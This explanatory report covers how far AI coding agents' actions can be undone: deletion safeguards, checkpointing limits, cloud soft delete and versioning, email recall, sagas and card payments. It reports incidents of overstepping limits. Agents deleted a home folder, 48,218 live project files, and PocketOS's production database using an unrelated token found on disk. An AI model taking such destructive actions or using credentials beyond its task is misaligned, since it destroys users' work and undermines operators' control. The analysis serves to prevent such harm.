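Before deleting files, software can expand the pattern into a full list of targets, check each one, and pass the list to the delete command instead of the pattern. It has to follow any links to each file's actual location. The report on Cursor's forum proposes several such checks, including a ban on recursively deleting the root of a drive or any folder that contains the agent's current folder.

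A guard that limits what a command can delete should be tested on files that nobody needs. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude for a way to clean up temporary files. The model wrote a delete script meant to work only inside the `/tmp` folder. To test whether the script would refuse other targets, the model ran it on Guillemot's home folder, and the script deleted the folder. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision". Many of Guillemot's files were also on GitHub, and another coding agent pieced together others from fragments on the disk.

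### The 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, on the Russian site SecurityLab.

The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on a TechRadar report, the developer had told the agent to make repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

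The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. These led to the live project. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, rather than the junctions themselves.

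After the script ran, the agent wrote, in translation, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." According to its log, the script had deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files.

A checker that looked only at the paths could have missed this, since a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's folder. It would have had to find out where each junction led. A file count in a preview would also have been a warning sign, because the total was more than seven times the number of files in the mirror itself.

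The developer used Git, which normally keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Git stores them in a `.git` folder inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. InternetUA reports that Git's list of file names survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could list thousands of files but not restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

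Claude Code has an undo feature called checkpointing. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and saves copies of the files that the agent changes with its file-editing tools. The user can run `/rewind` to restore the files, the conversation or both.

Checkpoints still exclude changes made by shell commands. According to the documentation, "These file modifications cannot be undone through rewind." In the 48,000-file case, the checkpoints could have held at most the files that the agent had also edited with its editing tools.

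An editing tool's arguments include the file's path, so Claude Code can copy the file before the edit. A shell command does not come with a list of the files it will change.

Rewinding can therefore undo only part of a change. Suppose an agent uses the edit tool to rename a function in the file that defines it, then updates 40 other files with one shell command. Rewinding restores the old name in the first file, but the other 40 still use the new one, so the program no longer works.

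If the agent has changed files only through the shell, the menu has no option to restore code. The user can still rewind the conversation, but this removes the command from the agent's context and leaves its effects on the disk.

Rewinding in Claude Code also usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic advises using Git for those edits. Rewinding skips symbolic and hard links too, and warns how many it skipped. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one.

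The limit on shell commands also applies to agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* lists the three tools that checkpointing covers: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limit in another coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, which doesn't track commands such as `rm file.txt`.

Software could avoid predicting a command's targets by copying the entire project folder before every shell command. The copy would have protected the 48,218 files if it was stored where the script couldn't reach it. It wouldn't have helped the Mac user whose agent deleted `~/`, since most of those files were outside the project. It also can't reverse a command's changes to a remote database or another company's service.

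## How soft delete and versioning change what can be undone

An agent usually can't copy another company's storage before each call, but the company may keep the old data itself. If it does, a delete or an overwrite becomes reversible, even though the agent sends the same request.

Cloud companies rent out virtual disks called volumes. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the command `linode-cli volumes delete 12345` is irreversible. When a customer of the hosting company Railway deletes a volume on its website, Railway keeps the data for 48 hours in case the customer wants it back. This is a soft delete, which hides or marks an object and keeps its data for a time. Versioning keeps an object's earlier contents whenever someone overwrites or deletes it.

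### Amazon S3

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Programs store files with PUT requests and remove them with DELETE requests.

New S3 buckets have no versioning. If an agent uploads a new `report.txt` to one, S3 replaces the old file, and if the agent deletes `report.txt`, the content is lost. The agent can't undo either call using the call's arguments or response.

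When the owner of an S3 bucket turns on versioning, each upload adds a version with its own version ID and leaves the older versions in place. A DELETE that contains only the file's name removes no versions. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, S3 instead adds a delete marker, a placeholder with its own version ID that makes the service behave as if the file no longer existed.

The table shows `report.txt` through two uploads, a deletion, and the calls that undo the deletion and the second upload. Real version IDs are long strings of characters.

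| Request | New version ID in the response | Stored versions, newest first | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUT "draft" | v1 | v1 | "draft" |
| PUT "final" | v2 | v2, v1 | "final" |
| DELETE | v3 | v3 (marker), v2, v1 | An error |
| DELETE version v3 | None | v2, v1 | "final" |
| DELETE version v2 | None | v1 | "draft" |

Versioning changes the state from a single document to a list of documents. The upload then passes the injectivity test because it adds an entry and leaves the others alone, so it never turns two different lists into the same list.

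An agent that has lost the response could therefore list the versions of `report.txt` and remove the newest. But if a colleague has since uploaded a corrected report, the agent would destroy the colleague's version instead of its own. If the agent has the ID v2 from the response, it can remove its own upload and leave the colleague's as the current version.

Retrying a delete can make it harder to undo. Tencent Cloud, whose storage service has similar delete markers, explains that deleting a file that already has a marker adds a second one. An agent that times out and repeats its DELETE may therefore create two markers but learn the ID of only one. If it removes only that marker, the file stays hidden. It has to list the versions to find the other marker, and check that a colleague didn't add it by deleting the file on purpose before removing it.

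#### The same command can restore or destroy a file

AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* gives a command for removing a delete marker. With example values filled in, it looks like this:

`aws s3api delete-object --bucket my-bucket --key index.html --version-id v3`

The command can bring the file back if v3 is a delete marker, but if v3 is a version with content, the command destroys that content and AWS cannot recover it. The agent can't tell which it is from the ID, but it can find out by listing the file's versions first, because S3 lists delete markers separately.

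People who use AWS's website face the same confusion. AWS's *Managing delete markers* tells users to undelete a file by selecting its delete marker, choosing "Delete" and typing "permanently delete".

According to AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted*, an agent needs the `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` permission to remove a delete marker and has to use the AWS account that owns the bucket. An owner who grants this permission so that the agent can undo its deletions also allows it to delete old versions permanently.

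The agent can avoid needing this permission by reading the old version and uploading it again, which requires permission to read versions (`s3:GetObjectVersion`) and to upload files. In the example, after replacing "draft" with "final", the agent would read v1 and upload "draft" as a new version. Readers get the old text again, and S3 still has "final", so someone can reverse the undo. The list of versions is longer than before, which matters only if the history counts as part of the state.

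S3 versioning doesn't cover tags, the labels users can attach to a file. Changing a version's tags overwrites the old ones without creating a new version, so an agent that might need the old tags has to read them before changing them.

### Restore calls in other services

Alibaba Cloud's *Delete marker* describes a scheme much like Amazon's, in which removing the marker makes the most recent earlier version current again. The table compares services where a delete can leave the data in place with Akamai's volumes, where it can't.

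| Service and delete call | How to restore | What the restore needs | How long it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 with versioning: DELETE without a version ID | Delete the marker | The marker's version ID | Until a person or an automatic rule deletes the old versions |
| Alibaba Cloud storage with versioning: same call | Delete the marker | The marker's version ID | Until the old versions are gone |
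| Tencent Cloud storage with versioning: same call | Delete the marker | The marker's version ID | Until the old versions are gone |
| Railway: `volumeDelete` | Open a restoration link | The link, which Railway emails to administrators | 48 hours |
| Akamai: `volumes delete` | None | | |

None of these restores needs only the original arguments. Other services offer restores that do, because the deleted object keeps its name or identifier:

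- Gmail's programming interface puts a message in the trash with `messages.trash` and takes it out with `messages.untrash`. Both calls take the message's ID. Gmail deletes messages from the trash after 30 days.
- In Google Drive, an agent trashes a file by setting its `trashed` field to true and restores it by setting the field to false. Drive also empties its trash after 30 days.
- In Snowflake, a cloud database, `UNDROP TABLE orders` reverses `DROP TABLE orders`. By default this works for one day.
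- Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and encryption keys, can recover a deleted secret by name, by default for 90 days.
- AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) doesn't delete an encryption key immediately. The agent schedules the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead and can cancel it with the same key identifier.

Moving a message or file to the trash sets a flag, so the agent should check that flag beforehand. If the item was already in the trash, undoing the operation restores something that a person had thrown away.

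### Why a restore may fail

An agent can't assume that a service keeps old data. By default, Google Cloud Storage turns on a seven-day soft delete for new buckets, but S3 leaves versioning off. An agent can check whether an S3 bucket has versioning on before it deletes anything, but turning versioning on afterwards doesn't bring back a lost file.

An owner can also suspend versioning. S3 then keeps the existing versions, but AWS explains that new ones get the version ID "null". A file can have only one version with that ID, so the second upload after the suspension replaces the first. An agent that sees several old versions of a file could wrongly conclude that its own overwrite is reversible.

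Storing old versions also costs money, so owners often set rules that delete them after a certain number of days. An agent with permission to change these rules can destroy old versions without sending a delete request for them. A soft delete can also become permanent before anyone notices it if the retention window is short. If an agent soft-deletes a volume on Friday evening and the window is 48 hours, the data are gone before anyone returns to work on Monday.

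Many services that offer soft delete also offer permanent delete. Gmail's `messages.delete` and Drive's `files.delete` skip the trash, and they take the same identifier as the reversible calls. A developer can protect users by giving the agent only the reversible tool. Key Vault has separate permissions for deleting a secret and for purging it, which destroys it before the retention window ends. An owner can also turn on purge protection, which blocks purges until the window ends.

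Soft delete can also cause name conflicts. While Key Vault holds a deleted secret called `db-password`, nobody can create a new one with that name. An agent that deletes the secret in order to recreate it gets an error, and purging the old secret would clear the error but make the deletion permanent. Snowflake lets users reuse the name of a dropped table, but if someone has created a new `orders` table, `UNDROP` fails until they rename the new one.

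A restore may also bring back the data without all the settings. After an agent cancels the deletion of a KMS key, the key is disabled, and programs can't use it until someone enables it. But the key may have been disabled on purpose earlier, so the agent should check whether it is enabled before scheduling its deletion.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers relied on. The founder's account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

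1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume.
2. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
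3. It used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, whose only argument was the volume's identifier, beginning `3d2c42fb`.
4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

The identifier doesn't show whether a volume belongs to staging or production. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with the request the agent sent.

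Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane writes that they couldn't, so every token had full authority. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane wanted a token meant only for domains to be limited to certain operations, which is different from limiting it to a project.

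#### Why the backups disappeared

Crane says the backups were lost because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. According to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab instead says that the API call set off a cascading delete that also removed the records that depended on the volume, which made the backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website. This wording suggests that the backup data still existed somewhere.

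An earlier Railway post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, supports part of Crane's account. In it, Abdelwahab explains that Railway destroys a volume's data on disk with `zfs destroy -r`. ZFS is a system for managing disks, and the `-r` option makes this command destroy a volume together with its snapshots, which are saved copies of its earlier state. Railway's volume backups are snapshots, so if the agent's request reached this step, it destroyed any backups still on the same machine.

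Under either account, one call removed the database and every backup that PocketOS could have restored by itself from Railway's website.

#### What Railway recovered

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had by then restored a three-month-old backup.

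On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had reserved, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, emails and Stripe payment records. Customers who had signed up within the past three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe continued to bill them.

Railway then recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane announces the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Accounts that end with three months of lost bookings rely on Crane's first post, which predates the recovery.

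Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes. Cooper counts from when he and Crane got in touch, not from the deletion, so this doesn't contradict the wait of more than 30 hours.

Railway keeps additional "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In its statements, Railway mentions both these and the customer's own backups but doesn't specify which copy it used. In either case, PocketOS depended on Railway's staff to restore the database, because no call available to the agent or to Crane would have done so.

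Eleven days earlier, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in the Railway forum post *Postgress volume lost* that they had used `volumeDelete` on the wrong one of two volumes, and asked for any internal snapshot Railway might have. An employee replied that the call deletes data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website. The employee didn't offer a disaster backup, so customers can't count on such backups to undo a deletion.

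### How Railway changed its delete call

Railway gave `volumeDelete` the same 48-hour delay within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, says the company made the change after an AI agent deleted a production database.

Railway already had most of the code. In Abdelwahab's earlier post, the function that deletes volumes takes an argument called `delayDeletion`. If this is true, and the request includes some further details, Railway takes these steps:

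1. It records when the deletion is due and emails the administrators.
2. It waits 48 hours for someone to cancel.
3. If someone cancels, it clears the date and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

If `delayDeletion` is false or the details are missing, the function deletes the volume immediately. So whether a deletion could be undone depended on an argument inside Railway's own software that didn't appear in the agent's request.

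In August 2026, alfer-svg reported in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that `volumeDelete` had returned "true" twice but the volume was still in the list. This is some independent evidence of the change, because a volume stays listed until its 48 hours are over. An agent could easily misread the listing as a failed deletion and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

#### Who can use the way back

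Abdelwahab writes that instant undo "exists now in the API", but in August 2026 Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described volume deletion as permanent and listed no call for restoring a deleted volume. Railway's command-line tool can delete, attach and detach volumes but has no command to restore them.

An administrator restores a deleted volume by opening the link in Railway's email. That link isn't in the call's arguments or response, so an agent without access to the administrator's inbox can't undo its own mistake. It can still tell the user what it deleted and when the restore window closes.

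It also has to know that the emailed link is the right way to restore the volume. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a forum thread from the summer after the change, describes a team that accidentally deleted a development database and tried to recover the data by attaching the volume to another service. The command reported success, but the team couldn't open any files and lost the data. Railway's automated reply explained that a soft-deleted volume is frozen and that the team should have used the link.

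The delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it, which erases the contents and keeps the volume. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing the volume of a production database. The user was told that a deleted volume could still be restored through the emailed link, but a wiped one was lost. The two actions have much the same effect on the data, and an agent may choose between them without knowing that only deletion can be undone.

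Railway's command-line tool refuses to delete a file from a volume if an AI agent runs the command. But the documentation mentions no such refusal for uploading a file with the `--overwrite` option, which also destroys the old content.

### Copies that the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Crane argues that a copy inside the "blast radius", the area that a single failure can destroy, isn't a real backup.

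Railway's current backup guide makes a similar distinction. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of backup for a PostgreSQL database:

- Volume backups are snapshots taken on a schedule. Wiping the volume still deletes them, and restoring an old one removes all the newer ones.
- Point-in-time recovery continuously archives the database's changes. It can recreate the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks, for instance just before a `DROP TABLE`. The customer has to turn it on in advance.
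- Dumps are complete copies that the customer exports. According to Railway, only dumps kept elsewhere survive if someone deletes the whole project.

Point-in-time recovery is the most useful of these for undoing an agent's SQL commands. It creates a second database, so the customer can copy the original versions of the damaged rows back into the first and keep any orders that arrived after the mistake. Restoring a whole snapshot would lose those orders.

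The guide suggests keeping the dumps in a separate storage bucket, either at Railway or at another company. A token like the one at PocketOS covers everything in the customer's Railway account, so the agent could still reach a bucket in that account. A bucket at another company is safer, provided its password isn't stored where the agent can find it.

S3 offers a stricter protection called Object Lock. In compliance mode, nobody can permanently delete a locked version until its retention period ends. In governance mode, users with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can delete it sooner, so the agent shouldn't have that permission. A legal hold also blocks deletion until someone with the right permission removes it. An agent can still add delete markers or newer versions, but these don't remove the locked version.

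An agent can also happen to lack access to a backup copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that on November 4, 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked it to renumber some pages. His files were in Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions on its own servers. Claude couldn't reach those versions, and Baude got the files back.

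## Messages and payments

An agent can't undo sending an email, even though it usually still has the full text and the recipient's address. A backup, which can restore a deleted file, can't remove the message from someone else's inbox. The agent knows which earlier state it would have to restore, the one in which the recipient had never seen the message, but no call can restore it because the effect is on another person.

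Payments have the same problem. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $100, and its software has saved the account balance from before the payment. Writing the old balance back into the company's books wouldn't return the money, and it would make the books wrong.

### Actions on the outside world

The database researcher Jim Gray described such actions long before language-model agents existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions in a transaction by what the system should do about them if the transaction fails:

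- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, must be undone. The system does this from a log of old and new values.
- Real actions can't be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. Theseus undid his journey by following the string back, but the Minotaur he had killed stayed dead. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray also said that word processors undo changes by keeping the old values, but that this works only for reversible actions and not for ones like drilling a hole in metal.

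Since nobody can undo a real action, Gray's system waits before carrying it out:

1. During the transaction, it only writes the action to a log.
2. If the transaction fails, it never performs the action, so nothing has happened outside.
3. If the transaction commits, it performs the action. Each action has its own name, such as a sequence number, so the system can discard duplicates if it has to restart halfway.

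An agent that takes orders could hold each confirmation email until the order is saved in the database. Gray classes ordinary message operations as protected, which makes sense as long as the system holds the message. Once a customer has read it, the message is a real action, which cannot be undone.

Gray says that once a transaction commits, it can be remedied only by a further transaction that makes up for it. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes an additional payment. Accountants have long corrected wrong entries in the same way, by adding a second entry rather than altering the original.

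In Gray's longest example, a human travel agent books flights, cars and hotels for a customer who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the travel agent can't abort it and has to send a cancellation. Gray proposed that every such step should return the name and parameters of its compensating transaction, and that the system should log these. As a last resort, the compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Recent agent software such as RAC takes much the same approach, pairing tools with compensations.

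### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned compensation into a general method. They wanted to speed up databases in which a long transaction locks data for hours and makes everyone else wait. A saga splits the long task into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step Tᵢ, although the last step may not need one. The system then guarantees that either all the steps run, or some of them run and their compensations follow in reverse order:

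T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Each step commits immediately, so other customers can see a booking before the system cancels it. An ordinary transaction would hide the booking from them.

Restoring the earlier data can be the wrong way to compensate. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the agent's booking makes it 41, and another customer's booking then makes it 42. To compensate for the agent's booking, the system has to subtract one, leaving 41. Writing back the saved 40 would lose the other customer's reservation.

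*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, in which an employee gets a 10% raise and then a separate $5 raise. If the weekly wage starts at $1,000, the first raise brings it to $1,100 and the second to $1,105. Cancelling the first raise should leave $1,005, but dividing $1,105 by 1.1 gives about $1,004.55 because it also shrinks the $5. The system has to subtract the $100 that the first raise added, so it must have recorded that amount.

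Compensations can also fail. If one contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying an alternative version of the code, or letting a programmer repair it while the saga waits. They also describe sagas that need no compensations, because every step will eventually succeed if the system retries it enough times. Calculating the interest on a bank's accounts is one example.

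For actions outside the database, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second letter that explains the problem, and a mistaken cheque with a request to the bank to stop payment. The request prevents the payment if it reaches the bank in time, but the second letter doesn't unsend the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem also concede that it may not be possible to undo the firing of a missile. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, gives the compensation for that as "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit corrects the database, but an apology is the only remedy for the firing itself.

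#### Putting the irreversible step last

If a saga contains a step that cannot be compensated, Stonebraker and colleagues require that step to come last, so that no later failure can require reversing it. Their example is a machine that pays out cash. If its drawer jams, the program can neither finish nor go back, and a person has to resolve the problem. They treat a customer's return of goods as a new workflow, because otherwise the irreversible step would no longer be the last one.

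Many tasks contain two irreversible steps, such as paying a supplier and emailing a confirmation, and they can't both be last. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, also allows an irreversible action after the point of no return if the system can retry it until it succeeds. The agent should therefore pay first and then send the email. If the email fails, the agent can retry it without reversing the payment. In the opposite order, a declined payment would leave the supplier with a false confirmation.

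### From the send call to the inbox

An email passes through several hands:

1. The agent calls `send_email` with an address, a subject and a text. Its email service puts a copy in the sender's Sent folder and returns a message identifier.
2. The service finds the server that handles the recipient's mail and passes the message on through SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail between servers.
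3. The receiving server accepts the message. It may store it, filter it or forward it to another address.
4. The recipient's phone and computer download copies, and the phone may show the first lines in a notification.

SMTP has no command for withdrawing a message after the receiving server has accepted it. An agent may think it can undo a send because the send call returns an identifier, as other create calls do. If the agent passes that identifier to Gmail's `messages.trash`, the call succeeds and the message disappears from the user's Sent folder, but the recipient still has a copy.

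Several products nevertheless offer an "undo" or "delete" button for messages, and these buttons do quite different things.

#### A delay before sending

Gmail's Undo button cancels a message that Gmail hasn't sent yet. Users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, there is no way to recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

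Within the period, the undo is exact from other people's point of view, because nobody has received the message. This is Gray's deferral, except that the message goes out when a timer expires rather than at commit. The undo button is part of Gmail's own apps, and the Gmail API has no equivalent call, so mail that an agent sends through the API isn't delayed.

The agent's developer can add a stage before sending when a message can still be cancelled. The agent can create a draft for a person to send, or its software can hold outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes. Slack, a workplace chat service, has such a queue for scheduled messages. When an agent schedules a message, the response includes an identifier, which the agent can pass to *chat.deleteScheduledMessage* to delete the message if Slack hasn't posted it yet.

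A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A person who isn't watching may not notice within thirty seconds, but that is long enough for software to compare the recipient's address with the one in the user's request.

#### Recalling a delivered email

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, can delete a message that has already arrived. When a sender asks for a recall, Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient. Exchange intercepts it and tries to hard-delete the original from each mailbox. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, Exchange keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

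Before 2023, Outlook's message recall worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open and hadn't read the message. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate of over 90% for the new version, compared with 40% for the old one (about 50% in another passage of the same post). In a reply to a reader, Microsoft gave a rate of 98%, out of millions of recalled messages a day.

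These figures show how often Exchange deletes the message, whether or not anyone has read it. The success rate rose partly because the new version also deletes messages that people have read, unless an administrator turns this off. Suppose an agent emails a salary list to all 200 employees at 9:00 and its user recalls it at 9:10. The report may show 200 successes even though 60 people have already read the list.

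Even a successful recall can leave copies behind. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* lists several that it doesn't reach:

- Copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule.
- Copies that a mailbox automatically forwarded outside the organization.
- Copies in mailboxes under a legal hold, which remain visible in searches for evidence.

Exchange originally deleted recalled messages without telling the recipients. This confused people who had read a message and then couldn't find it, as Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for message recall feature in Exchange Online* explains. Since 2024, administrators have been able to set Exchange to notify recipients of a recall, either always or only if they had read the message. A notice explains why the message is gone but also draws attention to the mistake.

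At first, recall worked only within the sender's organization, for what Microsoft called privacy and legal reasons. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an extension to other organizations in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, with a rollout due to finish in early September. According to the announcement, an external recall fails unless the recipient's organization has turned the feature on and put the sender's organization on a list of trusted ones. An agent therefore can't tell from its own call, or from its own organization's settings, whether it could take back an external email.

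#### Deleting a posted message

Chat services usually keep one stored copy of a message and show it to everyone, so deletion is more effective than in email. Slack's *chat.delete method* requires the channel and the message's timestamp, which serves as its identifier. The agent knows the channel from its own arguments and gets the timestamp in the response when it posts the message, according to Educative's *delete messages*. Posting can therefore be undone from the response, like creating a ticket. An agent using a bot's token can delete only the messages that bot posted.

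Deleting the stored copy of a Slack message doesn't affect what Slack has already sent out. A colleague may have seen the text in a phone notification or copied it into an email. Another program may have read the message and acted on it, for instance by starting a software release. According to Slack's *admin oversight api*, large customers can also set their retention rules to preserve edited and deleted messages.

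Deleting a Slack message is harder to undo than posting one. The response to `chat.delete` contains the channel and timestamp but not the text. An agent that deletes the wrong message can repost it only if it saved the text, and the new message gets a new timestamp.

#### Calendar invitations

If nobody else is invited to a calendar event, an agent can undo the create call by deleting the event. When there are guests, the call also sends them invitations. Under the standard that most calendar programs use, an invitation contains a unique identifier for the event. To cancel the event, the organizer's program sends a second message with the same identifier, and each guest's program uses it to find the event and mark it as cancelled.

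The agent therefore has to send another message to undo the one it sent. Google Calendar's API lets a program delete an event without notifying the guests, but a guest whose calendar is with another company may then never learn of the deletion and turn up for the meeting. Even if the guests are notified, one may have turned down another appointment in the meantime.

| Action | What the agent needs | What stays behind |
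|---|---|---|
| Cancel during a sending delay | The queued message's identifier | Nothing outside the sender's account |
| Recall in Exchange | A recipient whose organization allows it | Forwarded and held copies, and what people have read |
| Delete a Slack message | The channel and timestamp | Notifications, retained copies, and what people have read |
| Cancel a calendar event | The event's identifier | Both messages, and any plans the guests have changed |
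| Send a correction | The recipient's address | Both messages |

### Card payments

A card payment also goes through a period in which the seller can cancel it cleanly. Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $100:

1. **Authorization.** The shop's payment processor asks the customer's bank whether the card is good for $100. The bank agrees and puts a hold on that amount. The customer can't spend it elsewhere, but no money has moved.
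2. **Capture.** The shop asks for the money. It can capture the whole $100 or less.
3. **Settlement.** The banks transfer the money, usually within a few days. The processor deducts its fee and pays out the rest to the shop.

Before capture, the shop can void the payment, cancelling the authorization and telling the bank to release the hold. Some processors also allow a void after capture, until they send the day's payments for settlement. After that, the shop can only make a refund, which is a second payment in the opposite direction.

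Voiding a card authorization almost completely undoes it, but the customer may still have received a notification, and some banks take days to release the hold. If the card was near its limit, the bank may have declined another purchase while the hold was in place. An authorization also expires by itself, typically after about a week for online payments.

Many processors capture a payment immediately after authorizing it, so the agent has only a moment to void it. With Stripe, a developer can delay capture by setting `capture_method` to `manual` in the original request. The agent then captures the money with a second call, and can cancel the payment until then. Cancelling or refunding the payment requires its identifier, which Stripe returns in its response.

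#### The cost of a refund

Stripe's standard US fee for an online payment with a domestic card is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20 on a $100 payment. Stripe keeps this fee when the seller makes a refund, and PayPal also keeps its original fee.

| | Customer | Seller | Processor and banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −$100.00 | +$96.80 | +$3.20 |
| Full refund | +$100.00 | −$100.00 | $0.00 |
| Total | $0.00 | −$3.20 | +$3.20 |

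If an agent mistakenly charges 1,000 customers $100 each and then refunds them all, its company loses $3,200, or $3.20 per charge.

Refunding only the excess from an overcharge costs the seller less than reversing the whole payment and starting again, which would be the natural approach for a file. Suppose a customer was charged $100 but should have paid $90. The fee on a correct payment would have been $2.91, leaving the seller with $87.09. If the agent refunds the full $100 and charges $90, the seller pays both fees and keeps $83.89. If it refunds only the extra $10, the seller keeps $86.80, which is 29 cents less than with a correct payment.

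A refund doesn't always restore the customer's original balance. It usually takes several days to reach the card, and if the card is in another currency, the bank may convert the refund at a different exchange rate from the original payment. A refund can also fail if the customer has closed the account, and the seller then has to find another way to return the money.

A refund is hard to reverse. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, it generally can't pull the money back and has to charge the card again, which requires the customer's permission.

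#### When the agent doesn't know whether it has paid

When a payment request times out, the caller can't tell whether it took effect, as with any other create call. Stonebraker and colleagues note that most platforms rely on the payment service to recognize a repeated request. If the service can't do this, they suggest that the platform compare the balance before and after the request.

Say an account held $500 before the agent tried to pay $100. If it now holds $400, the payment went through. If it holds $450, someone else has used the account, and the agent can't tell whether its payment went through. If it still holds $500, the agent can try again, but the balance isn't conclusive because the first request may still be on its way. The arc42 guide warns of the same race with refunds, where a system gives up on a charge and compensates for it before the charge arrives.

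### Who can reverse a payment

An agent that buys something is less able to undo the payment than one that sells, because the seller issues voids and refunds. The payment network determines whether the payer can get the money back without the recipient's consent.

The payer can dispute a card charge with the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the claim, it takes the money back through the card network, and the seller can contest this but not veto it. The time limit for most disputes is about 120 days. The payer needs a valid reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, so they can't dispute a charge just because an agent ordered the wrong size.

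In the US, wages and many bills go through the ACH network. ACH rules let a sender reverse a payment only for certain errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, and only within five banking days of settlement. The sender doesn't need the recipient's permission, but the recipient's bank can return the reversal if the money is no longer in the account.

The arguments of a transfer between accounts are enough to calculate its reversal, but the reversal works only if the recipient's balance covers the amount or the account may go below zero. Suppose the recipient had nothing, received $100 and spent $80. Taking back $100 would leave −$80. Stonebraker and colleagues miss this condition when they argue that software can always back out a transfer because adding to one balance and subtracting from the other can each be reversed.

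European direct debits let a company collect money from a customer's account. A consumer can demand a refund from the bank within eight weeks without giving a reason, but a wire transfer is final once the recipient's bank has received it.

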